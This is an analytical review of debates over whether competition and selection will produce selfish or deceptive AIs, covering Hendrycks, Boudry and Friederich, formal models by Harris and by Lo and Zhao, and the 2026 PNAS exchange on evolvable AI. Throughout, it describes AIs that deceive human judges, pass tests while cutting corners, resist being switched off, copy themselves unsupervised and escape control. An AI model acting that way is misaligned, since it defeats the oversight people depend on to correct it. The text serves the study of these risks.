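Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives predictions from more specific assumptions. In the model, programs design their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power each successor receives, which is its fitness. These programs can differ greatly from their predecessors, and the process never returns to an earlier design, whereas biological mutations are small and roughly reversible. Under these assumptions fitness need not rise, and it can fall towards zero if every program's only possible successor is worse than itself.

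Harris then adds two conditions: fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, whose descendants are all identical to it. Average fitness then converges on the highest level that any reachable program can attain. If humans allocate computing power by their own judgement, and fooling them adds to a program's fitness on top of its real abilities, the programs evolve to be both capable and deceptive. The danger of deception that Hendrycks described therefore follows from fairly simple conditions, although selection towards fitter AIs is not assured in general. Harris suggests rewarding AIs for performance on well-defined computational tasks, which would be harder to fake than an impression on a human judge. The model leaves out communication between AIs and any ability to adapt to how humans behave, both of which could greatly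 affect deception.

An obvious objection to Hendrycks is that people choose which AIs to copy, as farmers choose which animals to breed. He replied that the distinction between artificial and natural selection isn't useful here because developers choose whatever keeps them competitive, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He thinks anyone who dismisses natural selection has to show that AIs will adapt slowly, that there will be few kinds of them and that there will be little competition. A critic could instead accept that competition will be intense but deny that it rewards selfishness. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) makes this domestication objection, arguing that even a ruthless market may not favour selfish AIs while people plan the selection intelligently.

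### Why cooperation might leave humans out

Animals often cooperate. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's young. Hendrycks examined the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour and argued that they would lead AIs to help one another but not humans.

Reciprocity means helping those who may return the favour, or building a reputation that attracts help from others. It works only when both sides have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens because they gain little from it, and Hendrycks thought AIs far more capable than humans would gain about as little from cooperating with people.

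Lo and Zhao have since modelled this. In their model, an AI can put all its resources into making more copies of itself or use a fraction *c* of them on a service to humans. If the service only makes humanity richer and so better able to support every AI, selection never favours it, because selfish competitors receive the same support without giving up any resources. Humans have to reward the helpful AIs in particular. Suppose they reward a helpful AI with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*, and the reward is worth a fraction *B* of what an AI normally produces. Selection favours complete helpfulness if *rB* ≥ *c*, where *r* = 2*s* − 1 measures how accurately humans target the reward. If helping takes 10 percent of an AI's resources and *s* is 0.9, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough. If *s* is 0.6, the reward has to be 50 percent.

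Helping can also work as insurance. Copies of one model share weights and often infrastructure, so a single failure can disable them all. If humans restore the helpful copies first, some helpfulness is worthwhile even without everyday rewards. Suppose such failures occur in 2 percent of generations, helping lowers fitness by 10 percent, and humans never restore a selfish copy. Selection then favours helping about 20 percent of the time if the AIs can't restore themselves. Once their own capacity for repair reaches about a fifth of what humans provide, selection favours never helping.

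Lo and Zhao thus agree with Hendrycks that reciprocity weakens as AIs become independent, but in their model people can make helpfulness an advantage until then. Selection may also work against the people who do this, since they have to put in the effort of checking which AIs deserve a reward, while everyone shares the benefit of better behaved AIs.

Kin selection explains why animals help their relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed the standard rule in 1964, and *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) states it as *br* > *c*. Selection favours a cooperative act if the benefit to the recipient (*b*), multiplied by the relatedness between recipient and actor (*r*), exceeds the cost to the actor (*c*), with benefit and cost measured in fitness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours an act that loses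 the actor one offspring only if it gives the sibling more than two.

The rule can also be written *c*/*b* < *r*. Hendrycks appears to have reversed it, since he wrote that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness. His slides compare the cost with the similarity between the two parties and leave out the benefit. His conclusion still holds, because if the relatedness between humans and AIs is close to zero, almost no benefit to humans is large enough to satisfy the rule. Two copies of the same model may have a relatedness near 1, so selection could favour one copy helping the other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Hendrycks therefore expected kin selection to make AIs favour one another. He also observed that humans, who are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, don't treat cows well.

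Groups whose members cooperate can also outcompete groups whose members don't. But for this to favour AIs that cooperate with humans, groups of humans and AIs would have to do better than groups made up only of AIs, and Hendrycks saw no reason why they would. Group selection also makes rivalry between groups fiercer, as among chimpanzees, which are kind to their own troop and merciless to others.

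Gardner shows that these obstacles are not really separate, because kin selection and group selection are two ways of dividing up the same covariance in the Price equation. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule is a statistical association between the traits of those who interact, which shared ancestry usually produces. In Lo and Zhao's model, human attention plays a similar role by ensuring that help goes to helpful AIs. Selection can therefore favour helpfulness even though humans and AIs are dissimilar, as long as something else produces the association.

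Hendrycks argued that the remaining hope, that more intelligent AIs will also be more moral, depends on three claims: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs that know them act on them. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each claim and considers them independent should be only about 51 percent sure of all three. An AI that wanted to maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that produced more of it from the same energy. An AI that followed Kant's ethics might never lie to people or kill them but still let their lives get worse.

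### Remedies and their limits

Hendrycks compared safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but a stack of them may let nothing through.

Developers can train AIs on better objectives. In one boat-racing game, an AI trained to maximise its score learned to keep circling through the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the course. To avoid committing an AI to one flawed moral theory, Hendrycks suggested a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for several theories, in proportion to how likely people think each theory is to be correct, and follows the outcome of their bargaining. But no objective can rule out an AI that behaves well only during training. Volkswagen, for example, cheated American emissions tests, which were meant to reward clean cars, by installing software that reduced emissions during the test.

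Researchers can also look inside an AI or add internal safeguards. These could include checks on whether it is reporting its real beliefs, an "artificial conscience" that blocks immoral actions, and other AIs that search it for dangerous plans. Hendrycks admitted that neural networks may be too complex to understand, and that an honest AI can still be wrong about itself, as people can be. In one survey, 94 percent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. An AI that sincerely believed its harmful plan was safe would pass an honesty test.

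Even reliable AIs might produce bad results together. Hendrycks imagined commanders who are sure they will be defeated unless they use autonomous weapons, but who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of the weapons if they do. They might well accept that risk, and so might their opponents.

Hendrycks thought that the best defence against selfish AIs might be an "AI Leviathan", named after the sovereign power in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy. Many AIs with different aims, assisted by humans, would band together against any AI that tried to dominate the others. Early human groups may have restrained would-be tyrants in the same way, using weapons that let the weak resist the strong. The Leviathan would fail if one AI became stronger than all the rest combined, and collusion among its members against humans would be catastrophic. To prevent collusion, he wanted the Leviathan to depend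 on people, for instance by having members that could not function properly unless humans were doing well. But he conceded that AIs would operate more efficiently without humans, so selection would work against this dependence and might eventually produce AIs that got around it.

Governments could regulate AI as they regulate aviation, but Hendrycks wanted them to act before accidents happen. He pointed to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to show that rival countries can agree to limit a danger. But he noted that laws matter little when the enforcers break them. He also called for companies and nations to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures". That would address the cause, but competition makes such cooperation difficult.

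Hendrycks's most contentious advice was to give AIs no rights for the next several decades, and to avoid building any that can suffer or that deserve rights. A right not to be switched off would prevent people from removing selfish AIs from the population. He thought humans and AIs might someday share society fairly. The policy is easy to defend if developers can tell which systems can suffer, but by his own account this may be hard, because AIs that plead for their lives are likely to spread whether or not they feel anything. If people wrongly conclude that an AI can't suffer, they will deny protection to a being that needs it.

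### The shorter version

A few months later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave the argument a few pages in the chapter on the AI race in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The race is one of their four sources of catastrophe, along with malicious use, accidents within organisations and AIs that escape control. Reciprocity is the only mechanism of cooperation they discuss. They also add some more familiar examples, such as a recommendation algorithm that gains users by keeping people scrolling, so its owners refine it and their rivals copy it.

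They also apply the argument to AI companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that did not need to make money, then adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise capital. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which then decided that it, too, had to sell products. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that such people's values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". Competition did change both companies, but in 2026 both also slowed their work on new models without an agreement that forced them to, which would be hard to explain if their values had no chance at all.

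### Human control replaces conscious life

Hendrycks's version of the argument leaves out uploads and subsistence wages. He kept fast copying, but used it mainly to explain why selection might be intense. Instead of Bostrom's crowded economy of poor minds, he described companies and armies that replace their AIs with ones that work better. He gave more reasons than Bostrom for expecting variation among AIs, and he kept the claim that nobody can opt out alone. Companies and countries that resist automation fall behind, and a developer who builds an unselfish AI can't stop others from building a selfish one.

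Hendrycks argued that competition would select mainly against honesty, obedience to rules and concern for humans, whereas Bostrom had worried about the loss of consciousness and play. Fitness convergence would destroy consciousness and play too, but Hendrycks's main argument doesn't depend on it. He preferred many overlapping safeguards and didn't insist on a singleton, although a Leviathan able to defeat any challenger, or an agreement that ended competition, would come close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

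The largest change is in what people stand to lose. Hendrycks feared that humans would become a "second-class species" with no say over what happens to them, though he added that evolution could be bad for AIs too, since it might trap them in endless conflict and suffering. He would still consider a world run by conscious, flourishing machines a defeat if humans had lost control of it, whereas Bostrom would not have counted it as a catastrophe of the kind he described. Bostrom dreaded an "uninhabited society" of machines that feel nothing, while Hendrycks recommended that, for now, developers avoid building machines that can suffer.

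## The domestication objection of Boudry and Friederich

Hendrycks built no formal model to support his prediction of which AIs would spread, and the economist Tyler Cowen thought this was a serious gap. Cowen asked for a model in April 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. By Cowen's account, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent. Evolutionary biology and economics have many models, and Cowen did not see why anyone should reach such an extreme conclusion before applying some of them to AIs.

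One of the two factors Cowen wanted a model to include is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early years, as when users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Whether this makes AIs ruthless depends on whether people want ruthless agents working for them. Cowen did not look for ruthlessness in his own research assistants, but he thought demand for it would vary with the job, and he wondered about AIs in finance.

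The other factor is that people can offer AIs contracts. Economists study such contracts as principal-agent problems. For example, a shop owner (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) and can see the profits but not how hard the manager works. The owner could charge the manager a fixed fee and let the manager keep the remaining profits. A manager who doesn't mind risk would then work as hard as the owner wanted, because any profits lost by slacking would be the manager's own. A manager who dislikes risk would want a safer wage and would work less. Cowen expected the same of AIs. If they shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, so selection would work against shirking.

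Such contracts work only if the agent can't fake the result and the owner can enforce the terms. They would therefore work worst with AIs that are good at deception or more powerful than their owners. Cowen claimed only that they would help for a while. Lo and Zhao's 2026 model, in which people reward the AIs that help them, provides part of what he asked for.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich also stressed that people choose which AIs to copy, though they did not build a model either. They accepted that AIs can meet the Lewontin conditions but denied that selfishness follows.

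### Degrees of natural selection

The Lewontin conditions set a minimum, and very different processes can meet it. In a 2009 book, Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed placing populations in a "Darwinian space", in which each axis measures one property that affects how they evolve. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, reviewed the book and listed five of these properties:

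- Heredity: how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- Variation: how much individuals differ from one another.
- Competition: how strongly individuals compete with one another.
- Smoothness: whether small changes in an individual make only small differences to its fitness.
- Intrinsic causes: whether success depends on an individual's own features, such as the length of its limbs, or on accidents such as lightning.

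Populations that have enough of these properties are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution and can evolve complicated new structures. Others are marginal, for instance because heredity is so unreliable that improvements disappear before they can accumulate. Boudry and Friederich gave the examples of empires, which grow and shrink but have no offspring, and of most computer viruses, which make copies but don't mutate.

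A population can also become less Darwinian over time. An animal's cells descend from single-celled organisms that competed freely. But in most animals only the cells that produce eggs and sperm can contribute to the next generation, so a skin cell leaves no lasting descendants however vigorous it is. Godfrey-Smith called this change "de-Darwinizing". The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the idea to culture, where people increasingly design things that their ancestors copied without much thought.

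Boudry and Friederich thought AIs would probably be far from the paradigm cases of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so an AI may inherit features from many sources instead of one or two parents. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, whereas most biological mutations are small. Above all, engineers have some idea what a change will do and choose which versions to keep.

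Some of these differences matter more than others. Bacteria also exchange genes across lineages, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledged, and they still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Nobody can tell which traits will spread just from a population's position in the space. Godfrey-Smith offered the space as an aid to thinking, and O'Connor showed why it would be hard to use for measurement. A population that faces moderately smooth conditions everywhere could have the same average smoothness as one whose conditions are half flat and half jagged, even though the two would evolve differently. Boudry and Friederich's argument therefore depends mainly on who does the selecting, which is not among the five properties on O'Connor's list, although Godfrey-Smith called that list incomplete.

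Boudry and Friederich accused Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He used the minimal meaning to show that natural selection applies to AIs, then predicted that AIs would be selfish on the grounds that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. But that generalisation comes from wild animals and plants, which evolved under blind selection, with nobody planning the result. The minimal meaning also covers deliberate breeding, which can produce unselfish ones.

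Hendrycks had defended his usage by quoting Godfrey-Smith, who wrote in 2007 that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Godfrey-Smith was explaining why a general definition of evolution by natural selection need not separate the two. He added that preference and choice play a key role in many cases of "natural" selection, whether or not humans are involved. His remarks support Hendrycks in counting breeding as selection, but they don't show that breeders and blind selection favour the same traits. Boudry and Friederich were right to treat that as a separate question.

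### What dogs show

Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or keep them from breeding, so aggression towards humans lowers a dog's fitness. Dogs meet all three Lewontin conditions, since they vary, pass on their temperaments and reproduce at different rates, but selection has made them gentler.

Boudry and Friederich use "domestication" to mean that humans control which individuals reproduce. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AIs were fully domesticated when the paper appeared. People at OpenAI, for example, decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 competing in the wild and giving rise to it.

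A domesticated population is not necessarily safe, because its traits depend on what the breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and breeds such as the American Bully XL can be dangerous even to their owners. Likewise, if an army kept whichever AIs were best at killing, it would be breeding deadly AIs while fully controlling their reproduction.

Domestication can also be incomplete. In *The Selfish Machine*, a version of the argument for general readers, Boudry (2025) pointed out that dogs still sometimes bite and that farm animals struggle when someone tries to kill them. Thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation they inherited from their wild ancestors. Boudry wanted AIs to have no such instinct. AIs have no wild ancestors, so developers may have less to undo than dog breeders did.

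Hendrycks and his critics also disagree about what "selfish" means. Boudry and Friederich imagined someone saying that cocker spaniel genes cleverly manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by producing floppy ears. The ears would count as selfish in Hendrycks's sense, since they help to spread the dog's genetic information. But human taste already explains the ears, and the dog may be entirely devoted to its owner. Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish if it wants to continue existing, and perhaps to reproduce, regardless of what its designers want. Hendrycks's broader definition also covers some AIs that would be no more alarming than a spaniel.

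### Do markets favour unsafe products?

Companies that want to sell safe AIs might still cut corners to beat their rivals. Boudry and Friederich conceded that competition can lead to results that nobody intended, so they looked at how it had affected two other dangerous technologies.

Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. Passengers care a great deal about safety, regulators set standards for it, and an airline that neglects it can lose its reputation and a lot of money. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed helped to bankrupt the company.

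Safety standards for nuclear power rose over time, although early critics had predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would gradually lower them. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting accidents and waste. Boudry attributed much of this to public fear of radiation. He thought regulators had gone too far and made reactors so slow and expensive to build that the world burned more fossil fuel.

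These cases refute any general claim that competition must make dangerous technologies more dangerous. But both industries operate under strict rules, so the cases don't show that markets produce safety by themselves. Hendrycks, who also saw aviation as a model for AI, observed that aviation's rules were "written in blood", because regulators learned from crashes. Regulators can learn this way only if society can survive the early accidents and investigators can explain them.

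Boudry and Friederich discussed two reasons why AI may be harder to control than aircraft or reactors. One is AI's range of uses. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, and guard against each. But AI could help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power or seize computing resources, and regulators may not think of every danger in time. Boudry and Friederich replied that a system with many uses would also face many tests and rules, none of which would favour selfishness.

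The other reason is that developers don't fully understand how their models work. Boudry and Friederich compared developers to breeders before modern genetics, who changed plants and animals without knowing how inheritance works. Those breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, but they still chose what to grow, so a breeder doesn't need to understand a trait's causes to select for it. But the breeder does need to notice the trait, which is harder with an AI model because, unlike a potato, it can behave differently when somebody is testing it.

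### Breeders who have to compete

Hendrycks had anticipated the domestication objection in an appendix to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He granted that artificial selection can be powerful when there is only one AI, its designers face no competition and people do not yet depend on it. But he argued that real developers have rivals, who may build a more selfish AI that spreads further, and that once people depend on an AI, they may find it too late to change. He compared changing it at that point to trying to shut down the internet to redesign it for better security.

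His answer identifies a weakness in the comparison with dogs. A spaniel breeder doesn't go out of business because a neighbour breeds fiercer dogs, but an army could lose a war because the enemy's AIs operated under fewer restrictions, so its commanders might choose AIs they would rather not have. Boudry and Friederich accepted part of this point, writing that having human designers doesn't guarantee that products will reflect the designers' preferences.

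But the answer also changes what Hendrycks has to prove. If developers select whatever competition rewards, he has to show that customers, armies and regulators will reward selfishness, or at least fail to punish it. His main evidence is that developers have given up transparency for performance and that an AI willing to break the law has more options than one that isn't. Against this, Boudry noted that when chatbots encouraged suicide or urged a journalist to leave his wife, their makers hurried to fix them. He also argued that even hostile governments have no use for an AI that might turn on its makers. That seems right about what governments want, but they may not be able to tell whether a given AI would do so.

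The domestication objection mainly challenges Bostrom's third premise, that valued traits reduce competitiveness. In this version of the argument, those traits are honesty and obedience. Hendrycks's answer relies on the fourth premise, that nobody can opt out alone, but that premise no longer supports his answer if honest AIs sell better than dishonest ones. Boudry and Friederich claimed only that nobody had made a compelling case that dishonest AIs will sell better.

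### Does deception presuppose selfishness?

An intelligent AI might work out which traits developers are selecting against and hide them. Boudry and Friederich agreed that a selfish AI would try to do this if it understood its situation. But they pointed out that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. Deception could explain how selfishness survives breeding, but using deception to explain where the selfishness came from would be circular.

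Hendrycks did reason partly in this way. In the appendix, he assumed that an AI has some selfish traits and then explained why developers would struggle to remove them. The circularity is a problem only if natural selection has to produce the first selfish AI. Selfishness could instead arise in training, as Christiano feared with influence-seeking policies, or because self-preservation helps with almost any goal, and selection could then spread it. Boudry and Friederich explicitly left the argument about self-preservation outside their paper.

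Deception can also evolve without a motive. The killdeer, a North American bird, pretends to be injured, which leads predators away from its nest. Hendrycks stressed that this requires nothing like malice. An AI can likewise learn to tell its trainers what they expect to hear without wanting anything for itself.

Boudry and Friederich also argued that deception would count as Darwinian only if AIs became slightly more selfish over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively. They knew of no good reason to expect this. They did not deny that a deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe without natural selection, and remarked that the different cause would be little comfort to the victims.

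### How many corner-cutters must developers remove?

The dispute depends on whether developers can remove corner-cutters fast enough to offset their copying advantage. In the Price equation example, corner-cutters began as 1 percent of AIs and had a 10 percent copying advantage. Developers could hold that share steady by removing 10 of every 110 corner-cutters, or about 9.1 percent, in each generation.

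More generally, suppose that users copy corner-cutters 1 + *s* times as often as other AIs, and that developers delete a fraction *u* of the corner-cutters in each generation. The ratio of corner-cutters to other AIs is then multiplied by (1 + *s*)(1 − *u*) every generation, and it stays the same when *u* = *s*/(1 + *s*). If users copied corner-cutters twice as often as other AIs, developers would have to delete half of the corner-cutters in each generation to keep the ratio from rising.

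With the 10 percent advantage, different rates of removal have these effects:

| Corner-cutters deleted per generation | Ratio multiplied by | Share after 48 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 50% |
| 5% | 1.045 | 8% |
| 9.1% | 1.00 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.002% |

If every developer takes part, the task looks manageable, because a test that catches one in five of the AIs that cut corners is more than good enough. This favours Boudry and Friederich's objection, since developers don't need to find every bad AI or understand how any of them works, as long as they keep testing.

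The result changes if one developer has all the corner-cutters and deletes none of them. Even perfect inspection by the other developers makes no difference, because they have no corner-cutters to find. After 48 generations, the careless developer's AIs make up half the population. This is Hendrycks's point about rivals, and it means the removal rate has to be high enough wherever corner-cutters are multiplying. Regulators could enforce that, or customers could learn to avoid the careless developer. In aviation, customers and regulators punish unsafe companies so heavily that cutting corners may bring no advantage, in which case selection alone keeps unsafe companies rare.

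Detection can also fail gradually. Suppose one corner-cutter in ten and all its successors pass every test, while developers catch and delete half of the others in each generation. At first, developers delete 45 percent of all corner-cutters per generation, about five times as many as they need to stop the corner-cutters' share from growing. That share falls from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent in six generations, and the tests appear to be working. But by then almost nine in ten of the remaining corner-cutters are undetectable, and these still multiply 10 percent faster than honest AIs. The corner-cutters' share is back to about 1 percent by generation 24 and reaches half by about generation 72.

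The tests in this example delay the takeover by about 24 generations but don't prevent it. None of these AIs needs a motive to deceive anyone, and none has to become more deceptive than its predecessors. The takeover only requires that the tests miss a trait, that AIs can inherit it, and that developers don't discover this in time. A falling number of detected offenders is therefore weak evidence that domestication is succeeding. Developers may well discover the problem in time, since 72 generations could take decades if each generation is a new model, so the example doesn't show that domestication will fail.

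### When AIs reproduce without supervision

Domestic animals that escape and breed without human control go feral. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that it would be very dangerous for AIs to do the same. If an AI began to copy itself without supervision, as a computer virus does, and the copies varied, they could compete for computing time and money. Blind selection would then favour whichever copies survived and spread. Boudry and Friederich expected that, after many generations, the survivors would seek dominance and resist being switched off.

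Boudry and Friederich could not rule out that this would happen through human error or that somebody would cause it on purpose. They described an imaginary case from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier by shutting millions of robots inside a walled jungle and letting them fight for control of a factory. The winners program the factory to build their offspring, and the robots become smarter and deadlier. To keep AIs domesticated, Boudry and Friederich wrote, humans must always control which AIs make copies.

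Boudry and Friederich also argued that AIs could escape human control without becoming subject to blind selection. They saw no reason why highly intelligent AIs, which might design their own successors, would rely on a clumsy process of trial and error. They thought intelligence had already weakened natural selection among humans, since people in rich countries have few children and most of those children survive.

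But planning by each AI would not stop selection among AIs. If some AIs designed successors that spread as fast as possible and others designed successors with other interests, the fast-spreading kind would become more common. Hendrycks's "fitness convergence" works this way. To prevent it, the AIs would have to agree on limits and enforce them, which would amount to something like Bostrom's singleton.

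When they began the paper, Friederich was much more worried about AI than Boudry, who later wrote that they had met halfway. Friederich became less worried that evolution would produce selfish AIs but still feared other disasters, and Boudry began to take the evolutionary danger more seriously. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry called it plausible that some AIs would eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody released them on purpose.

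## The 2026 exchange over AI that can evolve

The domestication argument is reassuring only while humans decide which AIs to copy. In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, which warned that this control might soon weaken. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote the paper with the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry. The term "major transition" comes from a 1995 book by Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith and refers to the rare events that reorganised life, such as the origin of multicellular bodies.

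### What makes an AI evolvable

Müller's team call an AI system evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions in which it operates can undergo Darwinian evolution. The part that evolves can be much smaller than a whole model, such as a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) or an adapter (a small set of added parameters that changes how a model behaves). The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of the team's examples. Researchers have evolved better prompts, including prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In the AutoML-Zero project, researchers rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs made from basic mathematical operations.

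AI might also evolve faster than living things, which mostly have to wait for lucky mutations. An AI could pass on what it has learned, or take useful code from elsewhere, much as bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. In *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026), Rob Brooks writes that a language model might predict which function it needs in order to survive and then find the code for it.

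In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao modelled how much difference this makes. Each generation, the environment is in one of two states, and only individuals whose behaviour suits that state reproduce. Suppose that the likelier state occurs with probability *p* and that a fraction *f* of a lineage bets on it. A lineage that always makes the same bet dies out as soon as the other state occurs. In the long run it does best to split its bets in proportion to the odds, so that *f* = *p*. Any other split lowers its average logarithmic growth per generation by

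*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

If *p* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.5, the loss is 0.19, so the lineage typically ends each generation about 18 percent smaller than it could have been. Natural selection alone may take arbitrarily long to fix this if the best behaviour starts out rare. Individuals that pass on what they learn don't have to wait for a rare type to spread. Those that also try several variants of themselves and keep the best adapt even faster, as long as they learn effectively enough.

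But they may adapt to the wrong target. If the test they use to judge variants treats 0.6 as ideal, the lineage moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and stays about 9 percent below its potential in every generation. Trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake in this model, because mistakes are measured as lost growth. Bostrom feared that the fastest-growing behaviour would be the harmful one, in which case natural selection would make things worse.

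### Danger before human-level intelligence

Discussions of AI risk often focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans at every cognitive task. Müller's team considers this threshold arbitrary. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they suggest that a more critical threshold may be the point at which AI is complex enough to keep evolving greater complexity.

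Their examples from biology are simple organisms that harm more complex ones. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria, without aiming at anything, transformed the atmosphere with oxygen from photosynthesis and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI and people depend on some of the same resources. An AI that copied itself efficiently would therefore eventually take some that people need.

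These cases show that an organism can do great harm without being intelligent, but they don't show how likely an AI is to do so. The rabies virus evolved in mammals, whereas an AI that had only just begun to copy itself would have no such history. It might not need one, though, because it would have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In what Müller's team call the breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control which versions reproduce, as in domestication. In the ecosystem scenario, AIs compete in an open environment, and those that persist and spread become more common whether or not anyone wants them. The team agreed that the breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe.

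Müller's team thought that some current research was "edging closer" to an ecosystem, citing the Darwin Gödel Machine as their main example. This system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it and tests the result. Some changes make the agents better at improving themselves. Boudry objected that humans chose the coding problems used as tests, so humans still decide which agents reproduce. He is right about this system, and Müller's team acknowledged that such experiments remain in sandboxes (closed computing environments). But the same technique for producing new versions could be used in both scenarios, which differ in who controls the copying.

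### What digital organisms evolved

Researchers have studied digital evolution without a breeder for more than thirty years. In Tierra, Tom Ray's artificial world, self-replicating programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no other goal. According to The Brighter Side of News, parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from nearby programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then hyperparasites appeared that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also evolved, but cheats soon invaded them.

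In a later system, Avida, each organism had its own protected memory and earned rewards for performing logical operations. Conflict evolved there too. When researchers let hosts and parasites evolve together, the struggle between them repeatedly produced more complex functions.

Müller's team concluded that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", a passage quoted in the blog post *Evolving AI* (2026). Tierra in particular is good evidence that selfishness can appear in software without anyone programming it. But Tierra's programs could copy themselves from the start, and no customer or developer was choosing among them. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what feral AIs might become than of whether today's AIs will go feral, which is what Boudry disputes.

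### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

Müller's team thought the comparison with domestic animals was falsely reassuring. Farmers bred for thicker fur, tastier milk or bigger ears of corn, none of which helps an animal or plant escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability. Humans control other species largely because humans are cleverer, and every improvement in AI reduces that advantage.

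Boudry replied that programmers have been making chess computers stronger for decades, and that the computers now easily beat any grandmaster yet are no harder to control. In his view, intelligence does not bring a desire for dominance. Somebody would have to program that desire, or thousands of generations of blind selection would have to produce it.

A chess computer can only play chess, so it is weak evidence about agents that write software and use the internet. But the history of breeding doesn't entirely support Müller's team either. People bred dogs for obedience as well as looks, and according to the institute's own announcement, domestication made animals easier to control. AI developers also select for both ability and obedience. The outcome depends on whether greater ability weakens control faster than greater obedience strengthens it, and neither side offered a measurement of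 this.

Selection for one trait can damage another. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues gave groups of twenty AI agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with an altered copy of a successful one. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds in a market that fined agents for wrong answers, but fell from 37 to 10 percent in one that charged them for each token they wrote.

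In the second market, agents that wrote less kept more of their money, but they also stopped working through the problems. Their accuracy fell even though nobody had rewarded mistakes. One late prompt included the instruction "Silence is mandatory". The agents could not have been scheming, because they did not know the rules and received no feedback. Obedience might decline in a similar way if it tended to accompany some trait that costs money. Pilgrim's team could see accuracy falling and could have added a fine for wrong answers, but developers can't correct a loss of control that they haven't noticed.

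Müller's team also pointed out that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry answered that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders. He expected AI breeders' different tastes to produce many kinds of AI, making it less likely that one selfish kind would take over. He granted that AIs bred for bad purposes could do harm, as cigarettes do, but he attributed that harm to human intentions. But breeders with different purposes may want the same dangerous trait. A spammer and a spy, for example, would both prefer an AI that gets past filters.

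### The July exchange

Boudry condensed these arguments in a commentary published in PNAS in July. He agreed that blind evolution among AIs would be dangerous, but he thought Müller's team had exaggerated how close it was. He objected especially to their asking whether the world was nearing "a kind of Wuhan moment", because the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas humans have controlled the reproduction of AIs throughout their history.

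In the longer version of his argument, Boudry wrote that even feral AIs would probably not end the world. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and he expected an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won.

He did accept the team's warning that imperfect attempts to eliminate evolving AIs would select for the ones hardest to eliminate, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Tests that miss some corner-cutting AIs fail in the same way, because the ones they miss keep multiplying.

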